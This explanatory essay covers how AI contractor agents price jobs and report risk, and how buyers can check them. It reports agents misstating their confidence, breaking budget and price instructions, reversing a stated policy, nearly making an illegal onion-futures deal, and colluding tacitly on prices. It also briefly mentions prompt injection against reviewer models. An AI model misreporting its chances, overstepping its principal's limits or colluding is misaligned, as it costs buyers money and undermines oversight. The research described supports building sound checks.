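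For the customs job, the retailer would deduct $3 from the winner's payment. Winning would then be worth nothing in itself, so even a small multiplier would make honesty the best choice, however close the bids were. But the retailer has to know that winning is worth $3, and an owner may have lower costs than it admits or may want the job for the customer data that comes with it. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who knows the expert's stake only roughly can't guarantee an honest report, but can limit how far the report will be from the truth and how much worse the decision will be as a result. Those limits are tighter if the penalty is steeper for lies near the point where the decision changes.

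The mayor finds out whether it rained wherever she holds the ceremony, but the retailer sees results only from the bidder it hires. Boutilier leaves that harder case to research on decision markets, in which people forecast what will happen if a decision maker takes one option or another. The remedy there is to hire partly at random. The retailer gives every bidder a small, known chance of getting the job regardless of rank, and divides the score by that chance. If it hires the lower-ranked bidder for one declaration in 20, it multiplies that bidder's score by 20 on those occasions. In this example, the occasional worse hire would cost an average of 10 cents per declaration, but few retailers would accept such a hire for a flammable cargo.

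When the bidders are software, the retailer can also ask the losing bidder to draft a declaration without filing it, and have a customs broker check the draft. The draft costs another $2, plus the broker's time, and this method works only for jobs that a contractor can complete without consequences.

### Audited Pivot Scoring

Audited Pivot Scoring, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in October 2026, combines Boutilier's deduction with random audits and a charge for displacing other bidders. Each agent completes its work and then states the probability that the work is correct. The platform ranks the agents by these probabilities and selects the top few. It then audits agents at random, whether or not it selected them, and settles the payments.

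The platform must set each agent's audit probability before it sees the statements. It may check dangerous cargoes more often than T-shirts, but it must not check high bids more often than low ones, because bidders could then choose their figures to avoid the check. If it audits one agent in ten, it multiplies each audited agent's credit and score by ten, so an agent's expected total is the same as if it were audited every time.

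The table applies the scheme to Bidder 1 when Bidder 2 states 80%. A correct declaration saves the retailer $10, so a success earns a $10 credit. The score is a bonus of $10 × (1 − penalty). All amounts are averages.

| | Bidder 1 states 60% and loses | Bidder 1 states 90% and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the job | $0 | $3.00 |
| Deduction of that profit | $0 | −$3.00 |
| Credit for success | $0 | $6.00 |
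| Charge for displacing Bidder 2 | $0 | −$8.00 |
| Score | $7.60 | $6.70 |
| Total | $7.60 | $4.70 |

The charge is $8 because Bidder 2 stated an 80% chance of producing $10 worth of value. Economists call this a Clarke pivot charge, after Edward Clarke. Under it, a bidder profits from winning only if its true chance is higher than the chance stated by the bidder it displaces. Bidder 1's true chance is 20 points lower, so displacing Bidder 2 costs it $2 whether it wins by stating 81% or 90%. If its true chance were 79%, displacing Bidder 2 would still cost it 10 cents, whereas under the score alone it would lose less than half a cent by stating 81%.

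With only the credit and the charge, any figure below 80% leads to the same result for Bidder 1, so it could state 10% as easily as 60%. The score gives it a reason to state the true chance, because only that figure maximises the score. Zhou and colleagues prove that stating the true figure is a bidder's single best choice, whatever the other bidders state.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Boutilier's rule, which uses only the deduction and the score, already makes honesty the best choice for an agent that calculates perfectly. In the table, Bidder 1 would lose 90 cents by lying under his rule and $2.90 under theirs. The displacement charge is therefore useful mainly for agents that miscalculate their payoffs.

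The experiments are consistent with this. When a program chose each agent's statement to maximise its payoff, the platform selected the same agents under both rules as it would have with honest statements. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs that the program used, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under Boutilier's rule and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. But when the language models chose their own statements using the calculator, the platform made the honest selection on 92.5% of the 200 searches under Boutilier's rule and 85.5% under Audited Pivot Scoring. It never did so under the plain Brier score. Boutilier's rule, the simpler of the two, may be easier for a language model to follow. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either rule on agents without a calculator, so it is unknown how unaided agents would respond.

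They also replayed 50 database faults in which six specialist agents competed to have two diagnoses passed on. The two chosen diagnoses met the benchmark's standard 62.7% of the time under the plain Brier score and 90.7% under Audited Pivot Scoring. A program again chose the statements, so this test checks the mathematics on realistic material but is not evidence about how models behave.

The scheme needs strong assumptions. Agents must care only about average payoffs, not risk, and must not collude or look beyond the current job. The platform must know exactly what an agent gains from being selected. When Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error in that figure, the share of exact matches with the honest selection fell from 100% to 46.5%, or to about 15% under Boutilier's rule.

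Owners would also face erratic payments. If the platform audited one job in ten in the customs example, an honest Bidder 2 would pay $6 on nine jobs out of ten and collect about $190 on the tenth if it went well. In the experiments, auditing at that rate instead of auditing everyone made payments 15 times as variable on the web searches and 30 times as variable on the database faults. Somebody also has to fund the scheme. Two honest bidders would together collect an average of $15 on top of the $5 fee, and Zhou and colleagues leave open where that money would come from.

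The scheme also relies on agents doing the work before they bid. A search agent has already found its documents when it states its confidence, so the platform can audit an agent it did not select. A customs contractor normally starts work after it wins the bid, so the platform would usually have no work to audit from the losing contractors.

Even if all these conditions held, honest estimates could still be inaccurate. In the search experiment, the agents' own beliefs had an average Brier penalty of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have received for putting 50% on every answer. When the researchers had the agents discuss their estimates with each other, the penalty fell to 0.20, but the platform then selected worse documents because the discussion had improved the percentages and not the ranking. A payment rule can stop an owner from adding to its agent's errors and gives the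 owner a reason to invest in better estimates, but the agent's own errors remain until someone compares the estimates with results.

### Choosing a risk auditor

Seven parties could make that comparison. They differ in what they can observe, what they gain from a favourable or unfavourable finding, and how much they depend on the contractor.

| Risk auditor | Information | Incentive | Independence |
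|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Its instructions, logs and full record | Wins work by looking safe | None |
| Delegator | Results of the jobs it gave out | Bears the loss from a bad hire | High |
| Second model | Whatever its operator gives it | That of its operator | Low if it shares the contractor's model or owner |
| Marketplace | Results across many buyers | Earns more when more deals close | Partial |
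| Underwriter | Claims, and what applicants disclose | Pays the losses it has covered | High while it carries the risk |
| Paid certifier | What the contractor shows it | Wants to be hired again | Low if the contractor chooses and pays it |
| Public body | Records it can demand by law | No fee from the contractor | High, though political pressure is possible |

The contractor knows the most about its risk estimates but has the least incentive to judge them fairly, so it makes sense for the contractor to supply records and for someone else to judge the estimates. The delegator has a better incentive but less information. A retailer that sends each contractor only 20 filings a year will seldom collect enough records to recalibrate that contractor's estimates. The retailer's own agent may also have a narrower goal than the retailer does. If the retailer judges that agent by how cheaply it gets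 declarations filed, the agent has little reason to question a low bid that comes with a confident risk estimate.

A marketplace could pool the results of thousands of filings and would probably have the best data for recalibration. But if it takes a commission on every deal, it loses money each time a warning puts off a buyer. It may also favour its own agents. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse a related conflict, in which an online platform decides whether customers may let AI agents operate their accounts. The platform has sound reasons to block unsafe agents, but it can use the same power to protect its own business from competition. If customers decide instead, the company behind the agent invests too little in safety because it doesn't bear all the losses the agent causes. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise, under which the platform must admit any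 agent that meets verifiable standards and may refuse any other. Their evidence is a theoretical model with illustrative simulations, and in practice the compromise would depend on who issues the certificates.

An underwriter has the clearest incentive to estimate risk accurately, since it pays when its estimate is too optimistic. That incentive extends only to the losses its policy covers. An underwriter that insures the retailer's fines has no stake in the dock workers' injuries, and one with few competitors might overstate the risk to justify a higher premium. A second model has no stake in any of the losses. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewer model told to look for bugs gave more cautious estimates but was little or no better at telling good patches from bad ones, so such a reviewer is more useful as one of an auditor's tools than as the auditor.

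### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A contractor's owner that wants a certificate would normally choose a certifier and pay its fee. The certifier knows that the owner may switch to a competitor next year if the report is strict. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution.

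The researchers left this arrangement in place for a randomly chosen group of plants. The other plants each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

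A marketplace for AI agents could copy this design by collecting a certification fee from every contractor, assigning certifiers at random, and having a different certifier repeat a sample of the tests. However, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results do not show whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements or the pay for accuracy. The plants also faced a regulator that could act on a bad report, and most agent marketplaces have no such authority.

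An agent is also harder to measure than a chimney, where a technician can take a second reading and compare it directly with the first. A certifier needs dozens of test jobs to estimate one success rate, and an owner could submit a strong model for the tests and run a cheaper one afterwards. To prevent this, a certificate would have to name the model version and expire when it changes, and the certifier would have to slip unannounced test jobs into the agent's ordinary work.

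### Model validation in banks

Bank regulators have long worried about who checks the statistical models that banks use to estimate risks, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The best-known American guidance is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence".

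On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. Designers of checks for AI agents can easily overlook the need for standing. An auditor that correctly puts Bidder 1 at 60% does not help if the retailer's agent can ignore that estimate and award the job based on the 90% figure.

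Much of the routine would carry over to contractor agents. Validation generally comes before a bank first uses a model. If an urgent need prevents this, the regulators suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until the validation is complete. Afterwards the bank compares the model's output with what happened, and adjusts, recalibrates or rebuilds the model if they diverge. A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to get it validated, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A retailer hiring an unknown contractor is in a similar position, though it has less bargaining power than a large bank.

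The guidance is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because it records what regulators consider good practice and doesn't measure how well that practice works. The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. In Gujarat, however, a package of reforms that included changing who chose and paid the auditors made their work much more honest. The regulators may be more relaxed about organisation because validators usually work for the bank that would lose money on a bad model, so the bank's interest is closer to a delegator's than to a contractor's.

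The 2026 guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It is also not binding, so regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), along with an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

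The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners that does cover AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it creates no new requirements but raises the question of how well a bank can see what a vendor's agents are doing. Mayer Brown (2026), in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, reports that higher-stakes uses may call for more independent validation. The OCC bases this on what an agent is allowed to do, not on how advanced it is, so a simple program that can start payments may need more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems that give different outputs to the same input or change when a vendor updates them; most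 contractor agents do both.

American bank regulators have begun asking whether banks can track and audit the decisions of their AI agents, according to unnamed sources in the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). These questions apply only to banks, and a retailer that hires a customs agent on an open marketplace has no equivalent supervisor checking either side's estimates.

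### Cost, missing records and shared blind spots

Checking can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose a customs broker charges $10 to check a draft declaration. Auditing one in ten drafts from both bidders would cost $2.20 per job on average, including the losing bidder's extra drafts, while hiring Bidder 2 instead of Bidder 1 saves only $2. Auditing one in 20 costs $1.10 and leaves 90 cents, but the multiplier in the Brier example then has to rise to $667. If a mistake on a shipment would cost $1,000, hiring the better bidder saves $200, and the cost of the audit hardly matters. Some checks on small jobs are still worthwhile if buyers pool the results, because a hundred checked filings help correct every later estimate until the contractor's model changes.

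An auditor may also lack the records it needs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of automated decision system by whether they can supply six types of record an investigator would want. It concludes that systems that follow fixed rules supply five by design, while systems in which AI agents delegate to one another supply none reliably, because the evidence is split among different companies. This is one researcher's analysis, not a survey of working systems, but the obstacle is plausible. A customs contractor that hires a translation agent, for example, may have no right to see that agent's logs, let alone pass them to the retailer.

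But checking a risk estimate takes less evidence than investigating a failure. The auditor needs the probability the agent stated, recorded before the work began so that nobody can revise it, and a reliable record of whether the job succeeded. The marketplace could store the estimate, and the customs authority's decision provides at least part of the result. The auditor also needs logs when investigating why an agent failed or when the parties dispute who was at fault. A retailer can make access to these logs a condition of hiring, and Zhang and Xu include auditability among the standards for their certificates.

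A shared blind spot is harder to deal with, because it can make a useless check look successful. Suppose Bidder 2 gets 20 declarations in 100 wrong, and a reviewing model catches 80% of the mistakes it is able to recognise. If it can recognise all of them, four get through. If half of them come from a misreading of the tariff rules that both models learned in training, the reviewer passes all ten and misses two of the others, so 12 get through. Using a model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the three models in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues mostly agreed when they were wrong. A contractor could also hide instructions to the reviewing model in its paperwork, which is known as prompt injection.

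Before relying on the reviewer, the retailer can measure the overlap by mixing 50 old declarations that this contractor got wrong with correct ones and counting how many of the errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer that catches 45 is probably worth its fee. If it catches only 15, the retailer should send the drafts to a customs broker, or at least have the reviewer look up each code in the official tariff instead of relying on its own judgement.

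## Turning cost and risk into a price

A contractor that is paid only when it succeeds has to recover the cost of its failures from its successful jobs. Bidder 2 gets one customs declaration in five wrong. Five attempts at $2 each cost it $10, and the wrong filing costs another $10 if the contract makes the contractor cover that loss. The four successes then have to bring in $20, so Bidder 2's break-even bid, the price at which it expects neither profit nor loss, is $5 per declaration.

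In general, let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *L* the loss that the contractor must cover if it fails, *p* its chance of success and *b* the price it receives for a success. Its expected profit is

*pb* − *c* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is zero when

*b* = (*c* + *L*(1 − *p*)) / *p*.

Bidder 1 calculates a price of $3.33 from its stated success rate of 90%. At its true rate of 60%, it would need $10 to break even. A retailer's agent that picks the lowest price hires Bidder 1. On average, Bidder 1 then collects $2 per job (60% of $3.33), spends $2 on the attempt and pays $4 for wrong filings, so it loses $4. If the retailer can't make it pay for wrong filings, Bidder 1 breaks even and the retailer bears the $4. In both cases, hiring Bidder 1 wastes $2 per job, because attempts and failures together cost $6 with Bidder 1 and $4 with Bidder 2.

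A contractor that estimates its chances accurately might also bid $3.33 if it never expects to pay for its failures. It can leave *L* out of the formula, so its break-even bid is *c*/*p*, which is $3.33 when *p* is 60%. The retailer cannot tell from the price alone whether a bidder has overestimated its chances or doesn't plan to pay for its failures.

With the customs figures, the formula simplifies to 12/*p* − 10, so the same error in *p* changes the price more when the chance of success is low. A fall from 90% to 80% adds $1.67 to the break-even bid, while a fall from 60% to 50% adds $4. Agents tend to overestimate their chances most on hard jobs, where the price is most sensitive to the mistake. Errors about cost also affect the price. If a declaration really costs Bidder 2 $6 to prepare, its break-even bid is $10 instead of $5, even though its 80% estimate is right.

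Competition makes these errors worse. Suppose three contractors each have a true 80% chance of success but estimate it at 70%, 80% and 90%. They bid $7.14, $5 and $3.33. Their estimates are right on average, but the lowest bidder gets the work and loses an average of $1.33 per job. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder adds a margin to allow for it.

### Risk along a delegation chain

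Suppose one agent translates the supplier's invoice, another chooses the tariff code and a third completes the form. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody catches an earlier mistake, the declaration is right only 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if the three together still cost $2, the break-even bid rises from $3.33 to $6.46. With ten such steps, the chance of success falls to 35% and the break-even bid rises to about $24.

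Overconfidence compounds in the same way. If each of the three agents states a 95% chance of success but really succeeds 85% of the time, multiplying the stated figures gives 85.7% for the whole job, while the true rate is 61.4%. A 10-point error per step becomes a 24-point error for the job, and a contractor that multiplies its subcontractors' figures would bid about $4 when it needs $9.54.

The steps may not fail independently, especially if the agents share a model. If all three steps always failed on the same declarations, the chain would succeed 90% of the time. If no two steps ever failed on the same declaration, it would succeed 70% of the time. Independence is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for pricing a three-step job.

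Splitting a job among contractors adds costs that a buyer misses when looking at each step separately. A new contractor has to process the background material from the start, whereas one that did the previous step can often reuse its earlier processing at a discount. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows*, propose a payment rule that accounts for these costs. Each contractor reports its cost per unit of computing work, and the buyer's software assigns all the steps together. The buyer pays for each unit of work at the highest cost the contractor could have reported and still kept that unit. A contractor that exaggerates its cost therefore loses work without raising the price of the work it keeps.

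In synthetic tests on a job where one step fed 100 others, assigning the steps together cut computing costs compared with choosing the cheapest contractor for each step. The saving was 2% when each handover was small and 67% when it was sixteen times as large. But Liu and colleagues assume that the buyer already knows which contractors can do each step. Their rule would stop Bidder 1 from overstating its $2 cost but would not address its 90% figure.

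### MarketBench

MarketBench, which Fradkin and Krishnan published in April 2026, tests whether models can forecast well enough to bid. It uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source Python programs. Before attempting a task, each of six models read the problem and estimated its chance of fixing it in one attempt and how many tokens it would use. Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text, so the token estimate was a forecast of cost.

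A simulation then used the break-even formula, with a $2 penalty for failure, to turn the forecasts into bids. Each model bid without rivals against a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, which the simulation drew at random between zero and $1. A model whose bid was lower won the contract and received the reserve price if it succeeded.

| | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
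|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
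| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models' success rates were within six points of each other, but their estimated chances of success spanned more than 30 points. All six underestimated their token use, GPT-5.2-pro by a factor of 1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by a factor of 31. Part of this error may have arisen because the request didn't tell the models they could run tests and revise their work over many turns.

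Cautious forecasts led to high bids in the auction. With a $2 penalty, a model must state a chance of success above 67% to bid below $1, even if its tokens cost nothing. All three GPT models averaged less than that and won few contracts. A stated chance of 92.9% gives a bid of about 15 cents, which is lower than 85% of the possible reserve prices.

Gemini 3 Pro, the overconfident model, earned the most. About 80% of the tasks were within its ability, so most of the contracts it won were profitable. It also received the reserve price no matter how low it bid, and it had no better-suited rival to displace.

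However, the size of Gemini's lead is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty. A model that won 85% of the auctions and solved 81% of those tasks would collect about 39 cents per task in fees and pay about 33 cents in penalties. That leaves 6 cents before token costs, but MarketBench reports 30. Gemini could have earned more than that 6 cents by being more confident on the tasks it went on to solve, but its forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of its average success rate. By the same arithmetic, a model that always stated 81% would earn about 11 cents, and one that always stated 63% would earn nothing. Too much caution plausibly costs a bidder more than moderate overconfidence when most jobs are solvable, but the 30 cents is weaker evidence that overconfidence is profitable.

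The summary of past results improved the models' calibration, raising their average stated chance from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true 79.0%, but it barely changed the auction results. Average profit went from 8.5 cents to 8.2 cents, and the gap to perfect foresight narrowed only from 24 cents to 23. This is probably because the models' discrimination was still weak.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models competed for 50 of the tasks and a different model could try again after a failure. The market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts solved 24. When they repeated it, the market solved 23, fewer than the 27 solved when a single model assigned all the work. They attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won tasks better suited to other models. This harm could not appear in the auction without rivals. However, the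 two runs of the market differed by six tasks, so none of these gaps is reliable.

A single bid also doesn't show that a contractor could spend more or less on the work. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that contractors instead offer a schedule of budgets with a chance of success for each. Suppose Bidder 2 could raise its chance of filing correctly from 80% to 95% by spending $4 on a declaration instead of $2. Its break-even bid would fall from $5 to $4.74, because it would pay for fewer wrong filings. If a wrong filing cost only $1, the extra work would raise the break-even bid from $2.75 to $4.26. The retailer needs to see both options to choose sensibly between them.

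### An auction that expects errors

A contractor's forecast and the buyer's check on the finished work can both be wrong. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction that allows for both errors. Each contractor states its chance of success and its cost. The buyer multiplies the chance by the value of a success, subtracts the cost, and hires the contractor with the highest score. If the work passes the check, the buyer pays the contractor the value of a success minus the runner-up's score. If it fails, the contractor owes the buyer the runner-up's score.

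Suppose a correct declaration is worth $10 to the retailer. If both bidders are honest, Bidder 2 scores $6 and Bidder 1 scores $4, so Bidder 2 wins. It receives $6 when a filing passes and owes $4 when one fails. It collects $4 on average and spends $2, so it makes $2 per job. If Bidder 1 instead states a 90% success rate, it scores $7 and wins. But it then receives $4 for a pass and owes $6 for a failure. At its true success rate of 60%, these average to zero, so it loses the $2 it spends on each attempt.

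This works only if those debts are collected. If Bidder 1 keeps its $4 payments and ignores what it owes, it makes an average profit of 40 cents from a bid that should have cost it $2. Chen and colleagues suggest that contractors pay into a reserve beforehand.

Because the check decides the payment, a contractor does best to forecast the buyer's verdict, even where that differs from the truth. Chen and colleagues prove that bidding this forecast maximises a contractor's expected profit, provided that rivals' bids would not change its view of how the buyer will judge its work. The auction can therefore favour better work only if the check detects it. If the retailer relies on an automatic validator that passes 95% of filings from either bidder, both can honestly state 95%, so their scores tie and the auction cannot identify the better contractor.

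Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the value lost through errors. The limit rises with the size of the errors and the value of the job, and it can be too loose to help. In their simulated market, where a job is worth 20 units, the limit is 10 units if the bidders' errors and the buyer's are each typically large enough to turn a 50% chance into 62%. Hiring the worst of the five simulated contractors instead of the best would lose only 6.7 units.

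The simulation gave better results than the limit suggests. As the buyer's check became noisier, the market stayed close to the best achievable result if contractors allowed for the check's errors, but deteriorated sharply if they ignored them. Chen and colleagues then replayed questions from six benchmarks with 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their auction had the best combined score for cost and quality on all six, although its margin over the best alternative ranged from 0.0003 to 0.030 on a scale of 0 to 1. It also lost the least value when an AI judge replaced part of the true grading.

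In the benchmark tests, a small program trained on each model's past answers supplied that model's forecast. No language model estimated its own chances or tried to manipulate the auction. The results support pricing from past records, but they do not show whether the auction would work with agents' current self-estimates.

### When agents bargain

An agent can have the right price limit and still agree to a worse price. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models from 2025 or earlier bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller had the wholesale cost and instructions never to sell below it, and the buyer had instructions never to exceed its budget. Budgets ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost, at which no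 deal could satisfy both limits.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget as a buyer at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%. The rates were 6.3% and 5.8% for GPT-3.5, and 2.7% and 0.5% for the much stronger o3. No buyer exceeded a budget that covered the retail price. Many of the violations came when the buyer had too little money and should have walked away. Some agents also failed to walk away after the seller had stated its lowest price, and kept haggling until the 30-round limit.

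Generous budgets led some buyers to pay more than the list price. Some sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them, despite instructions to keep the figure private unless necessary. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure. Buyers also bargained less when they had more money. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels.

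Anthropic's *Project Vend* showed similar weaknesses with real customers. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, Claude merely noted the request. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one customer questioned the practice, Claude announced an end to discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

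Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models could always see what the shop had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among its most effective changes, but it also changed the models, tools and instructions, so the effect of any single change is unclear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

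A manager agent built on the same model was less useful. It announced a minimum margin of 50%, but it approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents were also ready to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January and pay the customer the difference if the market price rose. An employee stopped them by pointing out that US law bans onion futures. A minimum margin would not have prevented that deal, because the loss would have come later and had no fixed limit.

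A principal may not notice a bad price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals without asking anyone for approval. In parallel simulated markets, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to its prices.

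These experiments involved selling goods, so the agents didn't have to price a chance of failure. A contractor that bargains over a job could make the same mistakes on top of a bad estimate.

### Checks on an agent's prices

The contractor's owner can start with a price floor based on the agent's past results instead of its own estimate. If Bidder 1 has succeeded on 60 of 100 past filings, its break-even bid is $10, and the plausible range of success rates, 50% to 70%, gives a floor between about $7 and $14. Even the lowest floor is more than twice its actual bid of $3.33. The software that sends the bid should enforce the floor, because an agent can break a rule in its instructions under pressure, as happened in the bargaining experiments.

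The retailer needs a ceiling based on what it would pay elsewhere, such as a customs broker's quote. An account balance makes a poor ceiling because it is unrelated to what the job is worth. The retailer should also keep the ceiling out of the bargaining agent's instructions, so that the agent can't reveal it, and have a separate program reject any deal above it.

The retailer should also question prices that look too low. If it knows roughly what an attempt costs, it can turn the formula round and calculate the chance of success that a bid implies:

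*p* = (*c* + *L*) / (*b* + *L*).

A bid of $3.33 implies a 90% chance of success. If the marketplace's records show a 60% success rate, the bidder has probably misjudged its chances or doesn't expect to pay for its failures, and the retailer should find out which before it signs. Any bid below the $2 cost of an attempt loses money even if success is certain.

An owner may sometimes want to sell at a loss, for instance to win a new customer. Such exceptions should go to a person, or at least to a reviewer that doesn't share the agent's weaknesses. The manager in Project Vend did share them. An owner should also set its price floor independently, since agreeing on one with competitors could amount to price fixing.

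For each bid, the agent should record its reasons before it sends the price. A useful entry for Bidder 2 would read: cost $2, chance of success 80% from the last 100 filings, loss on failure $10, break-even price $5, margin 50 cents, bid $5.50. If the final price differs from this calculation, the entry should give the reason, such as a discount and who approved it. A model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with its decision, so the supervisor should rely mainly on numbers it can check later.

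The last check compares those numbers with what happened. Cost errors show up quickly. If an agent forecasts $2 and spends about $6 on each of its first five jobs, its owner already has good reason to raise its prices. It takes more jobs to establish that the predicted chance of success is wrong, since each job gives only a pass or a fail. The comparison should also cover refunds, credits and other concessions after the sale, because an agent can keep to its price floor and still return money to the buyer later.

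The owner's accounts will not always reveal the problem. If Bidder 1 has to pay for wrong filings, it gains $1.33 on each success and loses $12 on each failure, and the chance of at least one failure in five jobs is about 92%. If it doesn't have to pay, a failure costs it only the $2 attempt, and it breaks even at $3.33 per success. The retailer then bears the $4 average loss and has to find the error in its own records.

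## When pricing agents coordinate

An owner who checks its agent's price floor, reasons and results looks at one agent at a time. Two contractors could pass these checks and still charge far more than they would under competition, because each expects the other to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price.

Suppose two customs contractors each match Bidder 2, succeeding 80% of the time and breaking even at $5. A retailer has 100 declarations a month and will pay up to $10 for each. If both contractors bid $10 and split the work evenly, each expects to make $4 per declaration, or $200 a month. If one bids $9.90 instead, it wins all 100 and expects to make $392. But if its rival then drops to $5 and stays there, neither makes a profit. The cut gains $192 once and loses $200 in every later month, so contractors that plan to stay in the market keep bidding $10, and they don't need to communicate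 to do so.

With five such contractors, each makes $80 a month at the high price. A contractor that cuts its price gains $312, and it takes about four months of price war to cancel that gain. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain when there are more sellers, when sellers put little weight on future profits, or when they can't see each other's prices.

Economists call this tacit collusion and measure it against two benchmarks. At the competitive price, about $5 in the example, no seller could gain in the current round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, about $10, is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

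### Two sellers that see only each other's prices

Most later experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each round, both agents set a price at the same time, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They had plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit. They had no description of demand and no way to communicate with each other, though each could leave itself notes for the next round. Each product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

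The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, the first repeating that profit came first and the second mentioning that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. They averaged 1.69 under the second prompt and were substantially higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79, so the effect also appears in a newer model.

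To find out why, they restarted old runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Concern about price wars is therefore part of the reason, though each change was only about 5% of the monopoly markup.

The agents also lowered their prices after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment, but the response was mild. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next round. Under the experiment's demand formula, a seller that moved from 1.79 to 1.69 and stayed there would still earn more after a response of that size, even if the response built up over several rounds. Either the agents expected harsher retaliation than they usually got, or they were reluctant to change their prices.

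### More sellers, other models, less information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily collusion breaks down. They used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and set each agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. Two patient sellers priced 22% above the competitive level. The premium fell to 10% when one of them was short-sighted, and to 7% when one saw less of the market's price history. The premium was 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The fall after three sellers fits the simple arithmetic that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, but the rise from two to three doesn't.

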